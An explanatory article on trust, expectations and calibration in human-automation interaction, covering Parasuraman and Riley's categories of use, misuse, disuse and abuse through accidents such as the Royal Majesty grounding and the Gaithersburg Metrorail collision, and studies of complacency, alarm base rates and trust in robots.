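# Trust, expectations from fiction and dissonance in human-automation interaction

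## What do trust, expectation and dissonance mean in research on automation?

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people use, supervise and depend on machines that do work people used to do. The field developed around aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and now includes driver-assistance systems, robots and chatbots. Much of the research concerns mismatches between what people expect a machine to do and what it does. Those expectations may come from training, advertising, films or the machine's appearance. Researchers use separate terms for what a person believes about a machine, the person's attitude to depending on it, and what the person does, although everyday speech tends not to distinguish them.

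### Two accidents

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car went through flashing lights, a stop sign and a T-junction at 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. "I trusted the technology too much," McGee testified in Miami six years later, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). He had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it. The jury held Tesla partly responsible. In July 2026 three state attorneys general asked a federal appeals court to overturn the award,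 as Ifeng Technology's *Model S on Autopilot Kills Bystander* (2026, in Chinese) reported.

The captain of a Sukhoi Superjet made the opposite mistake in May 2012, on a demonstration flight out of Jakarta. *Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013) recounts the official Indonesian investigation. The aircraft's terrain warning system sounded one warning to pull up and then six to avoid terrain. The captain, who had been lead test pilot during the system's certification, switched it off and said the database might be at fault. The aircraft struck Mount Salak 38 seconds after the first warning, killing all 45 people aboard. Later simulations showed that the system had worked properly and that the crew might have escaped if they had responded within 24 seconds of the first warning.

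The usual names for these two errors come from *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse means relying on automation more than its performance warrants, as McGee did. Disuse means neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped, as the captain did. A driver who stops checking the road because the car seems to be driving well also shows complacency, which means checking automation too little because one assumes it is working.

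Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. A case that comes close is the June 2015 crash of a sightseeing floatplane, which hit a mountain near Ketchikan, Alaska, with its terrain alerts switched off, killing the pilot and eight passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the background in *Collision with Terrain, Promech Air, Inc., de Havilland DHC-3 N270PA, Ketchikan, Alaska* (2017). Regulations required a warning system that gave alerts below 700 feet in cruise, while other regulations allowed these aircraft to cruise at 500 feet. The alerts therefore sounded during normal, safe flying, and several tour pilots said they silenced them for this reason. The board did not use the word "abuse", and it attributed the crash to the pilot's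 decision to fly on in poor weather and to the company's culture. The tour pilots' low opinion of the alerts was based on experience, whereas the Superjet captain's guess about the database was wrong, but in both cases the warning system was switched off.

### Automation and autonomous systems

From here on, automation means a machine or program carrying out a task that a person did or could do. John Lee and Katrina See of the University of Iowa, whose review of the field is a standard reference, count as automation any technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This includes both a program that sorts alarms by urgency and one that lands an aircraft.

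An autonomous system is automation that chooses its own actions in changing conditions, such as a robot, a driverless car or an AI agent. The boundary between automatic and autonomous systems is blurred, but it matters for what the person is supposed to do. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, say roughly that people supervise an automatic system by watching its output for signs of failure, but work alongside an autonomous one and deal with it at the level of goals and decisions. By that standard, McGee treated a system that needed a supervisor as if it were autonomous.

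### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The most common definition of trust in this research comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes it as an individual's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person, so long as it acts on the individual's behalf. Under this definition, trust arises only when the individual cannot be sure of the outcome and stands to lose something if it is bad.

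Lee and See reached this definition by comparing earlier ones. Some scholars had defined trust as an expectation, for instance that another person will keep their word. Others had defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone, and a few as the resulting vulnerability. To organize these definitions, Lee and See used a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice, whatever one's attitude to it.

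Trust alone does not determine whether an operator uses automation. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators sometimes leave a system running even though they doubt it, because they are too busy to take over. Confidence in their own skill also matters, since operators who trust the machine may trust themselves more.

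McGee's case shows how hard it can be to infer an attitude from behaviour. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) quotes him telling police at the scene that he had dropped his phone and looked down. Tesla's lawyer argued at the trial that the dropped phone was the whole cause. McGee's later testimony added trust to the explanation. Drivers of ordinary cars also look down for their phones, so even a complete recording of the drive could not have shown how much McGee's opinion of Autopilot contributed to his looking down.

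Researchers cannot observe trust directly. Dekarske and colleagues note that many experiments use reliance as a stand-in, counting how often people accept a machine's advice or take back control. They instead asked people to rate their trust. Ratings have their own weaknesses, but they are meant to measure the attitude itself, while these counts measure only reliance.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well the system performs. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do, which may lead to misuse. They use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what the system can do, which may lead to disuse.

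The example below uses a task built by Dekarske and colleagues. A person has 20 seconds to search a grid for circles with an odd-coloured centre, while a software agent searches the same grid. At the end, the agent reports 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it has found, depending on the agent. Nobody tells the person how much each agent reports, but each has its own colour, so the person can learn. In the example, each agent finds ten odd circles, and the number a person expects it to report is a rough measure of trust. The two people in the example are invented.

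| Agent actually reports | Anna expects | Anna's error | Ben expects | Ben's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 8 | +6 | 4 | +2 |
| 5 of 10 | 8 | +3 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 8 | −2 | 6 | −4 |

Anna overtrusts the two weaker agents and slightly distrusts the perfect one. If the weakest agent reports two circles and Anna takes that for 80% of the total, she will estimate the total at two or three when it is ten. Ben is exactly right about the middle agent but greatly underestimates how much the three differ, since his expectations range over only two circles although their performance ranges over eight. Lee and See call this poor resolution. It differs from poor calibration because a person can be right on average and still fail to tell a good machine from a bad one.

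They add a requirement of specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function and moment. A driver who rightly trusts a car to keep its lane on a motorway might be wrong to trust it to stop at a junction on a dark country road, so asking only whether the driver trusts "the car" would miss this difference.

Calibration is harder to measure in real research than in this example, where Anna's expectations and the agents' reports are in the same units. Dekarske and colleagues had people rate their trust from 1 to 9, and it is not obvious which rating would be correct for an agent that reports half of what it comes across.

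### Mental models

Trust in a machine usually rests on a mental model, which is a person's working idea of what a system is, what it can do and how it will behave. McGee described his when he testified that if the car saw something ahead, it would warn him and brake. The Superjet captain seems to have had two conflicting models. Minutes before the warnings, he had shown a passenger the terrain display and said that terrain was no problem. The display probably showed no high ground because the aircraft was then pointing towards the sea. He also knew that the warning system depended on a stored database that could be wrong. When the alarm went off, he still believed that terrain was no problem and blamed the database.

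Mental models need not be detailed. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust, and a mental model may contain any of them: what the automation does and how reliably (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). People infer what they do not know. Someone who has seen a system perform well will assume its workings are sound, and someone who knows what it is for will guess how well it performs.

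With robots, the model also has to include the person. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots* (2025) attributes some problems between people and robots to users' preconceptions about how the robot should respond, what it can do, and what their own role is. Two people talking can usually notice and repair misunderstandings as they go, but such repairs depend on common ground that people cannot assume with a robot.

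### Expecting, wishing and imagining

An expectation is a prediction, such as that a robot will understand speech. A preference is a wish, which a person may hold without expecting it to come true. Imagination is broader than both, because people can picture in detail a machine they neither expect nor want. For example, anyone who has seen *2001: A Space Odyssey* can imagine a computer that refuses to open a door, but they need not expect this of their own computer.

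Studies often mix what people expect with what they want. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations*, complained that earlier surveys had reported people's expectations of social robots (robots that interact with people by following human social norms) without making clear whether respondents were predicting or wishing. Someone who says that robots should clean windows and should not mind children could be doing either. Horstmann and Krämer interviewed 13 students, asking first about expectations and then about preferences, and told them which was which. The answers differed most over feeling. Six students said they would like a robot to be capable of empathy and compassion, while eight said they did not expect robots to be capable of empathy. A questionnaire with only the item "robots should be empathetic" would not have shown that difference.

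Expectations about the future and the present can be confused in a similar way. Horstmann and Krämer asked the students, among other things, what kinds of robots they expected in about 50 years. The answers don't show what a person expects of the robot in front of them now, and only an expectation about that robot can be proved wrong within the hour.

In many experiments, participants read a description of a machine or look at a picture of one, and say how they would react, without ever encountering it. Wzietek, Siebert and Roesler (2024), in *Imagination vs. Reality*, studied both imagined and actual encounters with a robot that serves ice cream, because so much research had examined only hypothetical ones. Judgements about an imagined robot show only how people imagine they would react, until someone checks them against reactions to a real one.

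### The expectation gap and cognitive dissonance

The expectation gap is perceived performance minus expected performance. If Anna expects eight circles and the agent reports five, the gap is minus three; if it reports ten, the gap is plus two. Other researchers use the term, or the near-synonym "expectation discrepancy", a little differently. Julia Rosén, whose research is described in the University of Skövde's *What do you expect from a social robot*, means the difference between what users expect of social robots and what the robots can really do. *Clarifying Social Robot Expectation Discrepancy* defines it similarly. A gap of this second kind can go unnoticed for years. McGee's idea of Autopilot may have been wrong on every trip, but there was no shortfall for him to perceive when nothing stood in the road.

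Cognitive dissonance, a term from a theory by the American psychologist Leon Festinger, is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has just experienced. A wrong prediction need not produce it. A man who expects his robot vacuum cleaner to manage the stairs, sees that it cannot, and is not bothered has only an expectation gap. If he has praised the machine to his friends and now feels uneasy when it fails, dissonance is a reasonable name for the unease.

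Observers can easily confuse dissonance reduction with honest misjudgement. The Superjet captain believed he was flying over flat country, and when a warning contradicted this, he explained the warning away. The cockpit recording preserves what he said but no trace of discomfort, so we can't tell from it whether he was relieving dissonance or was distracted and made an honest misjudgement in a matter of seconds.

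### From control rooms to chatbots

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might govern dealings between people and automation much as it does dealings between people. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray studied the idea in the laboratory, and Lee and Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant, with a pump that sometimes failed, and rate their trust in it as they worked. Shoshana Zuboff watched paper-mill workers adapt to computer control, which some rejected. Much of the other research came from aviation. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings wrote the 1997 handbook chapter "Automation surprises", which MIT's *References for Issues in Automation (complacency & trust) topic* lists alongside work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens.

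The people in these studies were mostly trained operators, or volunteers standing in for them, and they used one system that had one job. With robots, people may have no previous experience or instruction. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people respond socially even to ordinary computers, and a robot with a face and a voice invites such responses far more strongly. Questions about first impressions, appearance and film robots therefore became central. Kristin Schaefer developed a scale for measuring trust in robots and wrote about robots in the media. Aike Horstmann and Nicole Krämer in Germany and Rosén in Sweden studied expectations directly. At the University of Southern California, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2022) studied how the shape of a robot's body affects what people think it can do in *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive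 Robot Embodiments*.

Research on chatbots uses terms from earlier work on automation, though not always with the same meaning. A bibliography entry for Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper lists among the later literature a 2025 study of students' "misuse" of ChatGPT. In a university that word can mean cheating, whereas in the 1997 paper it means relying on a machine too much. A student who copies out a correct answer from ChatGPT may be cheating without relying on it too much. The idea of calibration is also harder to apply to chatbots. It is simplest when a system has a single job, as a terrain warning system does. A chatbot will attempt almost anything a user types, and may be excellent at one request and poor at the next, so no single level of trust is right for all its uses.

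## What did Parasuraman and Riley show about how people use automation badly?

*Humans and Automation* appeared in the journal *Human Factors* in 1997. Parasuraman was then a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Riley worked for Honeywell, which makes cockpit equipment. The paper reviews earlier research, including their own experiments, with examples from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine. Parasuraman and Riley observed that most writing on automation concerned the technology itself, and set out to explain what people do with it. They had controlled experiments on misuse and on the decision to use automation, but relied more on a statistical argument and field reports for disuse, and mostly on accidents for abuse.

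### Use

Use, the first of the four categories, is a neutral term for operators choosing to switch automation on or off. The navigator of the cruise ship Royal Majesty made an ordinary decision of this kind in June 1995, when he set the autopilot to follow a programmed route from Bermuda to Boston. The autopilot could correct for wind and current, and the crew had used it this way for years.

Parasuraman and Riley found it hard to predict when people would use automation. *Humans and Automation* covers two studies in which operators' attitudes towards automation were unrelated to whether they relied on it, according to *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a set of reading notes on the paper. Operators said that they used automation when they were busy, but in experiments, increasing the workload often didn't change how much people used it. One reason may be that deciding whether to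 use an aid takes effort, and busy people have little to spare. The most useful predictor was whether operators trusted the machine more than their own skill. When they did, they tended to rely on it.

Riley studied the choice to use automation by giving people two simple computer tasks at once and letting them hand one to an automatic aid that sometimes failed. He tested university students first and airline pilots later. The pilots used the aid more than the students did and were more inclined to leave it on while it was failing. The task had nothing to do with flying, so their expertise gave them no special reason to prefer the aid. Perhaps they brought a habit from the cockpit, where automation is usually reliable. But pilots also differ from students in age and training, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Individuals within each group also varied widely.

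Later researchers tried to sort bad decisions by cause. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes between operators who do not realise they can choose between automatic and manual control, those who misjudge which would work better, and those who know which is better but choose the worse one anyway. Better information about the machine would help with misjudgement but would do little for a person who prefers to work by hand regardless of the results.

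### Misuse: the Royal Majesty

Fifty-two minutes after the Royal Majesty left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating position from heading and speed alone. It sounded an alarm for one second and showed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The autopilot did not detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted west. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

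The crew had ways of checking the ship's position, but several depended on the faulty GPS receiver. The officers marked the position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was doing dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm could not go off. Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, had the correct position at the site of the grounding, but the second officer never looked at it because he regarded it as a backup for when the GPS failed.

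There were also signs outside the ship. On the last evening the second officer did not see an expected buoy, but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported red lights that did not belong on the route, and later blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did nothing about either. The depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it at zero, the setting that kept it quiet in port.

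In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the ship's owner, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes of the grounding. It also blamed the company's training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw, so "misuse" covers only part of the accident. *On Your Watch*, a discussion of automation on ships' bridges, places the grounding in a wider pattern, in which a small fault sets off a series of misunderstandings between crew and machine, and the gap between where people think they are and where the machine has taken them grows unnoticed. On that account, one should ask why each check failed to close that gap, as well as why the officers trusted the GPS.

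Parasuraman and Riley described two mechanisms of misuse, and both fit this crew. The first is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for themselves. This can cause an omission error, when someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, or a commission error, when someone follows a machine's wrong instruction. The second is poor monitoring, or complacency.

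The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues later measured automation bias in volunteers who watched simulated flight instruments. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that volunteers with an automated aid missed about 41% of events when the aid failed to flag them. Volunteers without an aid missed 3% of the same events, though both groups could read the instruments. People with the aid did even worse when it gave wrong information.

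### The 1993 complacency experiment

The main experimental evidence for the argument about monitoring comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Across two experiments, 40 volunteers worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They had to keep a marker on target by hand and manage the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The volunteers were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed, and it did miss some.

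The researchers varied how reliably the routine caught malfunctions. At its better level it caught 87.5% of them, and at its worse level about 56%. For some volunteers it stayed at one level throughout, while for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes of automatic control, volunteers with the alternating routine caught more than twice as many of its failures as those with the constant routine.

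Some of the constant routines missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so high reliability does not fully explain this result. Constancy itself seems to have mattered, perhaps because a routine that changes every ten minutes reminds people to check it.

When volunteers monitored the engine gauges without automation, while still tracking and managing fuel, they detected over 70% of malfunctions. When they had the automation but no other work, they caught almost all of its failures, and its reliability made no difference. So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work and the automation let them attend to it. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* adds that briefly handing the task back to people improved their monitoring afterwards.

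The NTSB cited this experiment when it explained the Royal Majesty grounding. The comparison is reasonable, but the experiment probably understates the problem at sea. Even the better routine in the laboratory missed two of every 16 malfunctions, so the volunteers saw failures often, whereas the ship's officers had used a highly dependable navigation system for three and a half years. The board thought the officers might have concluded that they no longer needed to check the ship's position against a second source.

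### False alarms and disuse

Disuse often begins with alarms that go off when nothing is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley argued that designers make this worse by overlooking the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs. When the danger is rare, even an alarm that is excellent at distinguishing danger from safety can be wrong most of the times it sounds.

Suppose a danger is present in 1 case in 1,000. An alarm detects 99% of dangers, and it also goes off in 1% of safe cases. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 cases.

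| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are true, or about 9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(danger given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The first product is the chance of a true alarm, and the second product in the denominator is the chance of a false one. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 999 safe cases for every dangerous one. If the danger were present in 1 case in 100, half of the alarms would be true. If it were present in 1 case in 10,000, about 1% would be. The alarm is equally good at telling dangerous cases from safe ones in all of these examples. The term "false-alarm rate" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean the share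 of safe cases that set off the alarm (1%) or the share of alarms that are false (91% when 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous). Engineers can truthfully report a rate of 1% even when most of the alarms that operators receive are false.

Designers can raise the threshold so that the alarm needs stronger evidence. Suppose this cuts false alarms from 1% of safe cases to 0.1%, but also cuts detection from 99% to 90%. About 47% of alarms are now true, which tries the operator's patience far less, but the alarm misses ten dangers in every 100 instead of one. Designers of safety equipment usually prefer to avoid misses, because a missed danger may kill people and a false alarm seems to take only a moment's attention. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes a "cry-wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to start ignoring the alarm. The person and the machine together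 may then do no better than the person alone.

With the original alarm, there is about a 39% chance that the first ten alarms will all be false, if each is independent. An operator who has had ten false alarms in a row might well decide that the alarm is broken. People in that position respond more slowly, stop responding, or find a way to silence it.

Whether it is irrational to ignore an alarm that is wrong 91% of the time depends on the burden of responding and the harm at stake. The alarm raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to 9%, a ninetyfold increase, so it is informative. If a response would avert the harm, it is worth making whenever the harm is more than about 11 times as bad as the burden of responding. Looking out of a cockpit window near mountains easily passes that test, so a pilot who skips the check is guilty of disuse. Stopping a production line for an hour may not pass,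 and a person who ignores the alarm there may be right. In a survey in the early 1990s, pilots reported that they had deliberately not followed their collision-avoidance system's commanded manoeuvre in about a quarter of cases. These were not necessarily cases of disuse either, because some of the pilots may have had the other aircraft in sight.

A railway accident shows how dangerous disuse can be. In January 1987, three coupled Conrail locomotives ran past signals near Chase, Maryland, and into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and sixteen people died. Someone had taped over the whistle meant to alert the crew in the locomotive cab. A working whistle might have prevented the accident, though it might not have been enough, because the crew had also been smoking marijuana.

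The base-rate argument doesn't explain every nuisance alarm. The terrain alerts that the Alaskan tour pilots silenced came from conflicting rules, and would have sounded on routine flights however common crashes were. Disuse doesn't always involve alarms, either. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley suggested that operators might trust alarms more if the alarms showed how likely a danger was instead of just switching on or off. An operator who sees "possible" and then finds nothing has less reason to feel misled.

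### Abuse: the Gaithersburg collision

Operators commit misuse and disuse, while designers and managers commit abuse, often long before anything goes wrong. One case in the 1997 paper is a collision on Washington's Metrorail in January 1996.

Metrorail trains could run automatically, with an operator on board to monitor them. Operators were also allowed to drive by hand in bad weather until November 1995, when managers ended routine manual driving because they were worried about an increase in flat spots on the trains' wheels. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) reports that the change began as a spoken instruction and bypassed the railway's procedure for changing rules. That procedure would have given people from different departments a chance to point out problems.

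Heavy snow was forecast for the night of 6 January, and after ten o'clock the control centre began receiving reports of trains sliding past station platforms. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), one controller said he asked several times for permission to let operators drive by hand, and his superintendent refused each time. The superintendent did not remember being asked, but said he would have refused, because those were his instructions.

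Train T-111 overran one station by its full length of four cars and the next by one car. Nobody in the control centre foresaw the effect of the second overrun. Because the front of the train had stopped outside the station's track circuit, the train lost its assigned limit of 59 miles an hour and reverted to the track's maximum of 75. The operator radioed that he was doing 75. As the train approached the last station, he reported 35, but it was still doing more than 50. The controller on the radio later told investigators he had felt that "the system was doing what it was supposed to do", and that ordering manual control would have meant risking his job. The train went through the station and hit a parked train, killing the operator.

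The board blamed management. The automatic control system was designed on the assumption that trains could always slow down by at least 1.65 miles an hour every second, but on slippery rails the equipment that stopped the wheels from sliding could guarantee only 0.88. Managers had made automatic driving compulsory in all weathers without understanding this mismatch, and had denied controllers the authority to use their own judgement.

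Abuse can lead to misuse in several ways. If managers automate whatever they can, the people who remain spend most of their time monitoring, and the 1993 experiment suggests that they will do it poorly as soon as they have other work. They also get less practice, and the NTSB worried that Metrorail operators who never drove by hand would lose skill and self-confidence. Since people tend to rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves, a loss of self-confidence could increase reliance even if the machine had not improved. In Gaithersburg, though, the operator and controllers had little choice but to rely on the automation. Parasuraman and Riley defined use as voluntary, so this is better described as enforced reliance than as misuse.

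Abuse leads to disuse when designers choose an alarm threshold without considering how many false alarms the operator will face. Operators then disable the alarm, as with the whistle that investigators found taped over. Parasuraman and Riley pointed out that automation often moves human error from the operator to the designer instead of removing it. Their example was the sensor that detects whether an aircraft's weight is on its wheels. Designers use it to prevent pilots from operating certain controls in the air, but if the sensor fails on landing, it can lock pilots out of those controls when they need them.

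Parasuraman and Riley recommended keeping the operator informed, involved and in authority, even where full automation could do a particular job better. The Conrail collision at Chase is hard to reconcile with that principle, because an automatic brake that the crew could not override would probably have stopped the locomotives. Regulators later moved towards such brakes. *Humans and Automation* has no rule for deciding in advance whether to give people more authority, as the Gaithersburg accident suggests, or less, as Chase does.

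### Is complacency real?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the way researchers inferred complacency from missed failures. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so the best strategy is to look at each one according to how often it changes and how serious a miss would be. Even someone who follows this strategy perfectly will miss things. If a fault is visible for ten seconds and the best schedule allows one glance at that gauge every 20 seconds, a perfect monitor would miss half of the faults. Moray and Inagaki argued that before calling someone complacent, researchers must first work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

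The 1993 experiment did not meet this standard, because it measured how many failures people detected and had no benchmark for how often they should have checked the gauges. Some of the volunteers who missed failures may have been dividing their attention sensibly between three tasks. This objection is weaker for people whose routine consistently missed nearly half of the malfunctions, since they had good reason to keep checking. It is also hard to see why a good strategy would require people to watch a routine with alternating reliability much more closely than a steadily bad one.

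J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey met the objection more directly in an experiment published in 2008. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process-control system with help from an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would have to inspect to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare what participants checked with what they should have checked. Participants checked too little. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked more, but this did not eliminate errors when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis. Full verification is a demanding standard, and Moray and Inagaki might reply that it isn't the same as the best use of limited time, but the researchers set it before they looked at the results.

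Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on complacency and automation bias in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In complacency, people shift their attention from the automated task to other work. In automation bias, they may look at the relevant information but give it too little weight because the machine has already supplied an answer. Both occur in experts as well as beginners. They found that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

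On this account, complacency looks less like a character flaw. A person who shifts attention away from a machine that nearly always works is often acting sensibly, and gets more done. The harm appears only when the machine fails. This is uncomfortable for accident investigators, who see only occasions when the strategy went badly, because nobody reports the many uneventful voyages on which officers also ignored the Loran-C.

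### People working with AI advice

Researchers still use the 1997 categories. In a study of young pilots, Bender et al. (2025) describe their approach to cockpit automation as use, misuse or disuse. Leaving out abuse makes sense in a study of pilots, but it also shows how easily researchers who study operators can omit the category that concerns employers and manufacturers.

Research on AI advice has confirmed that professionals make commission errors. In an experiment published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists correctly rated about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Even the most experienced followed a lot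 of bad advice, which agrees with Parasuraman and Riley's statement that expertise does not make people immune. The results also suggest that experience helps considerably, although the most experienced group had only five people.

A person and an AI system may not catch each other's mistakes. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Accepting bad advice (misuse) and rejecting good advice (disuse) both lower the joint score, so the average does not show which of them people were doing. A more direct test of misuse is to impair the advice on purpose and see whether people follow it to a worse answer than they would have reached on their own.

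*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and finds that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. The two manufacturers take different approaches to control, each with its own risks. CSET also finds that users' misunderstanding of what a system can do contributes significantly to harm, and recommends that organisations set standards for how well users must understand the system.

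AI advice changes the task of monitoring most. The volunteers in 1993 had gauges that showed plainly when something was wrong, but someone reading a fluent answer from a chatbot may have no such signal and may have to redo the work to check it. As the system improves, checking becomes less rewarding because the same effort finds fewer errors. If the 1993 result carries over, people will check least where advice has been steadily good and they have plenty of other work. This is plausible, but an experiment with engine gauges cannot establish it.

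### What the paper says about expectations

In *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley conclude that misuse, disuse and abuse all stem from mismatched expectations among designers, managers and operators about how people will actually use the automation. These are mostly expectations about work: who will check what, and which part of the system will deal with a fault.

The Royal Majesty illustrates this. Raytheon, which made the GPS receiver, programmed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning and assumed that the autopilot would read the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a device identifying itself as a GPS would send only GPS positions, so it did not program the autopilot to look for the mark. The officers assumed that an alarm would warn them of any bad position. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest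 in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The warning was accurate, and the ship's owner did not buy the training that the company offered.

These findings concern people's experience with machines, not films, novels or news. The officers' confidence came from their equipment's years of good service. In the 1993 experiment, the difference between steady and changing automation emerged within about 20 minutes. Riley's comparison of students and pilots comes closest to addressing expectations formed elsewhere, because the pilots may have carried over a habit from the cockpit, but they would have formed that habit by operating other machines themselves. People who meet a robot for the first time have no such experience, and the 1997 paper offers no evidence about what they rely on instead.

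The experiments also suggest that expectations do not fully explain why people miss automation failures. Volunteers with no other task caught nearly all of the failures. Those with two other tasks could have held the same opinion of the automation and still missed many, because they were looking elsewhere.

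## What makes people trust a robot, and how is that trust measured?

By 2010 researchers had published about 30 studies of trust in robots. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the ones with usable results. Its co-authors included Parasuraman and Kristin Schaefer, who was then at the University of Central Florida.

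Soldiers' trust in robots has varied widely. One American bomb-disposal unit called its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. Another robot, SWORD, reached Iraq in 2007 in full working order, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe in dangerous situations.

### The 2011 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis converts the results of separate studies to a common scale and averages them. For theirs, Hancock and colleagues searched research databases for "robot" and "trust", adding 21 narrower terms such as "failure rate", "personality" and "culture". They also went through US Army reports and asked experts for papers they had missed. They found 29 empirical papers from 1996 to 2010.

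To be included, a study had to measure trust in a robot as an outcome, which excluded studies of on-screen decision aids. Participants had to watch or interact with the robot, which could be virtual, and the paper had to report enough statistics to calculate an effect size. Ten papers supplied 69 correlations, and 11 supplied 47 comparisons between experimental groups.

The researchers sorted possible causes of trust into three categories. Human causes included expertise, personality and attitudes to robots. Robot causes were either aspects of performance, such as reliability and false alarms, or attributes, such as appearance and how close the robot comes. Environmental causes, which included culture, related to the team and the task.

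They used two measures of effect. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely trust goes along with something else. The other measure, Cohen's *d*, compares two groups:

*d* = (average trust in group A − average trust in group B) ÷ standard deviation

If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, a *d* of 0.71 means that one group's average is about 11 points higher. By convention, *r* values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 are small, medium and large, as are *d* values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The pooled results are below, with the number of studies in brackets.

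| Cause | Correlation with trust (*r*) | Difference between groups (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Robot, all causes | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Everything together | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that the robot's performance affected trust most, that the environment had a moderate effect, and that there was little evidence for human causes. The result for performance is plausible, but the 0.71 comes from only two experiments, which agreed closely with each other.

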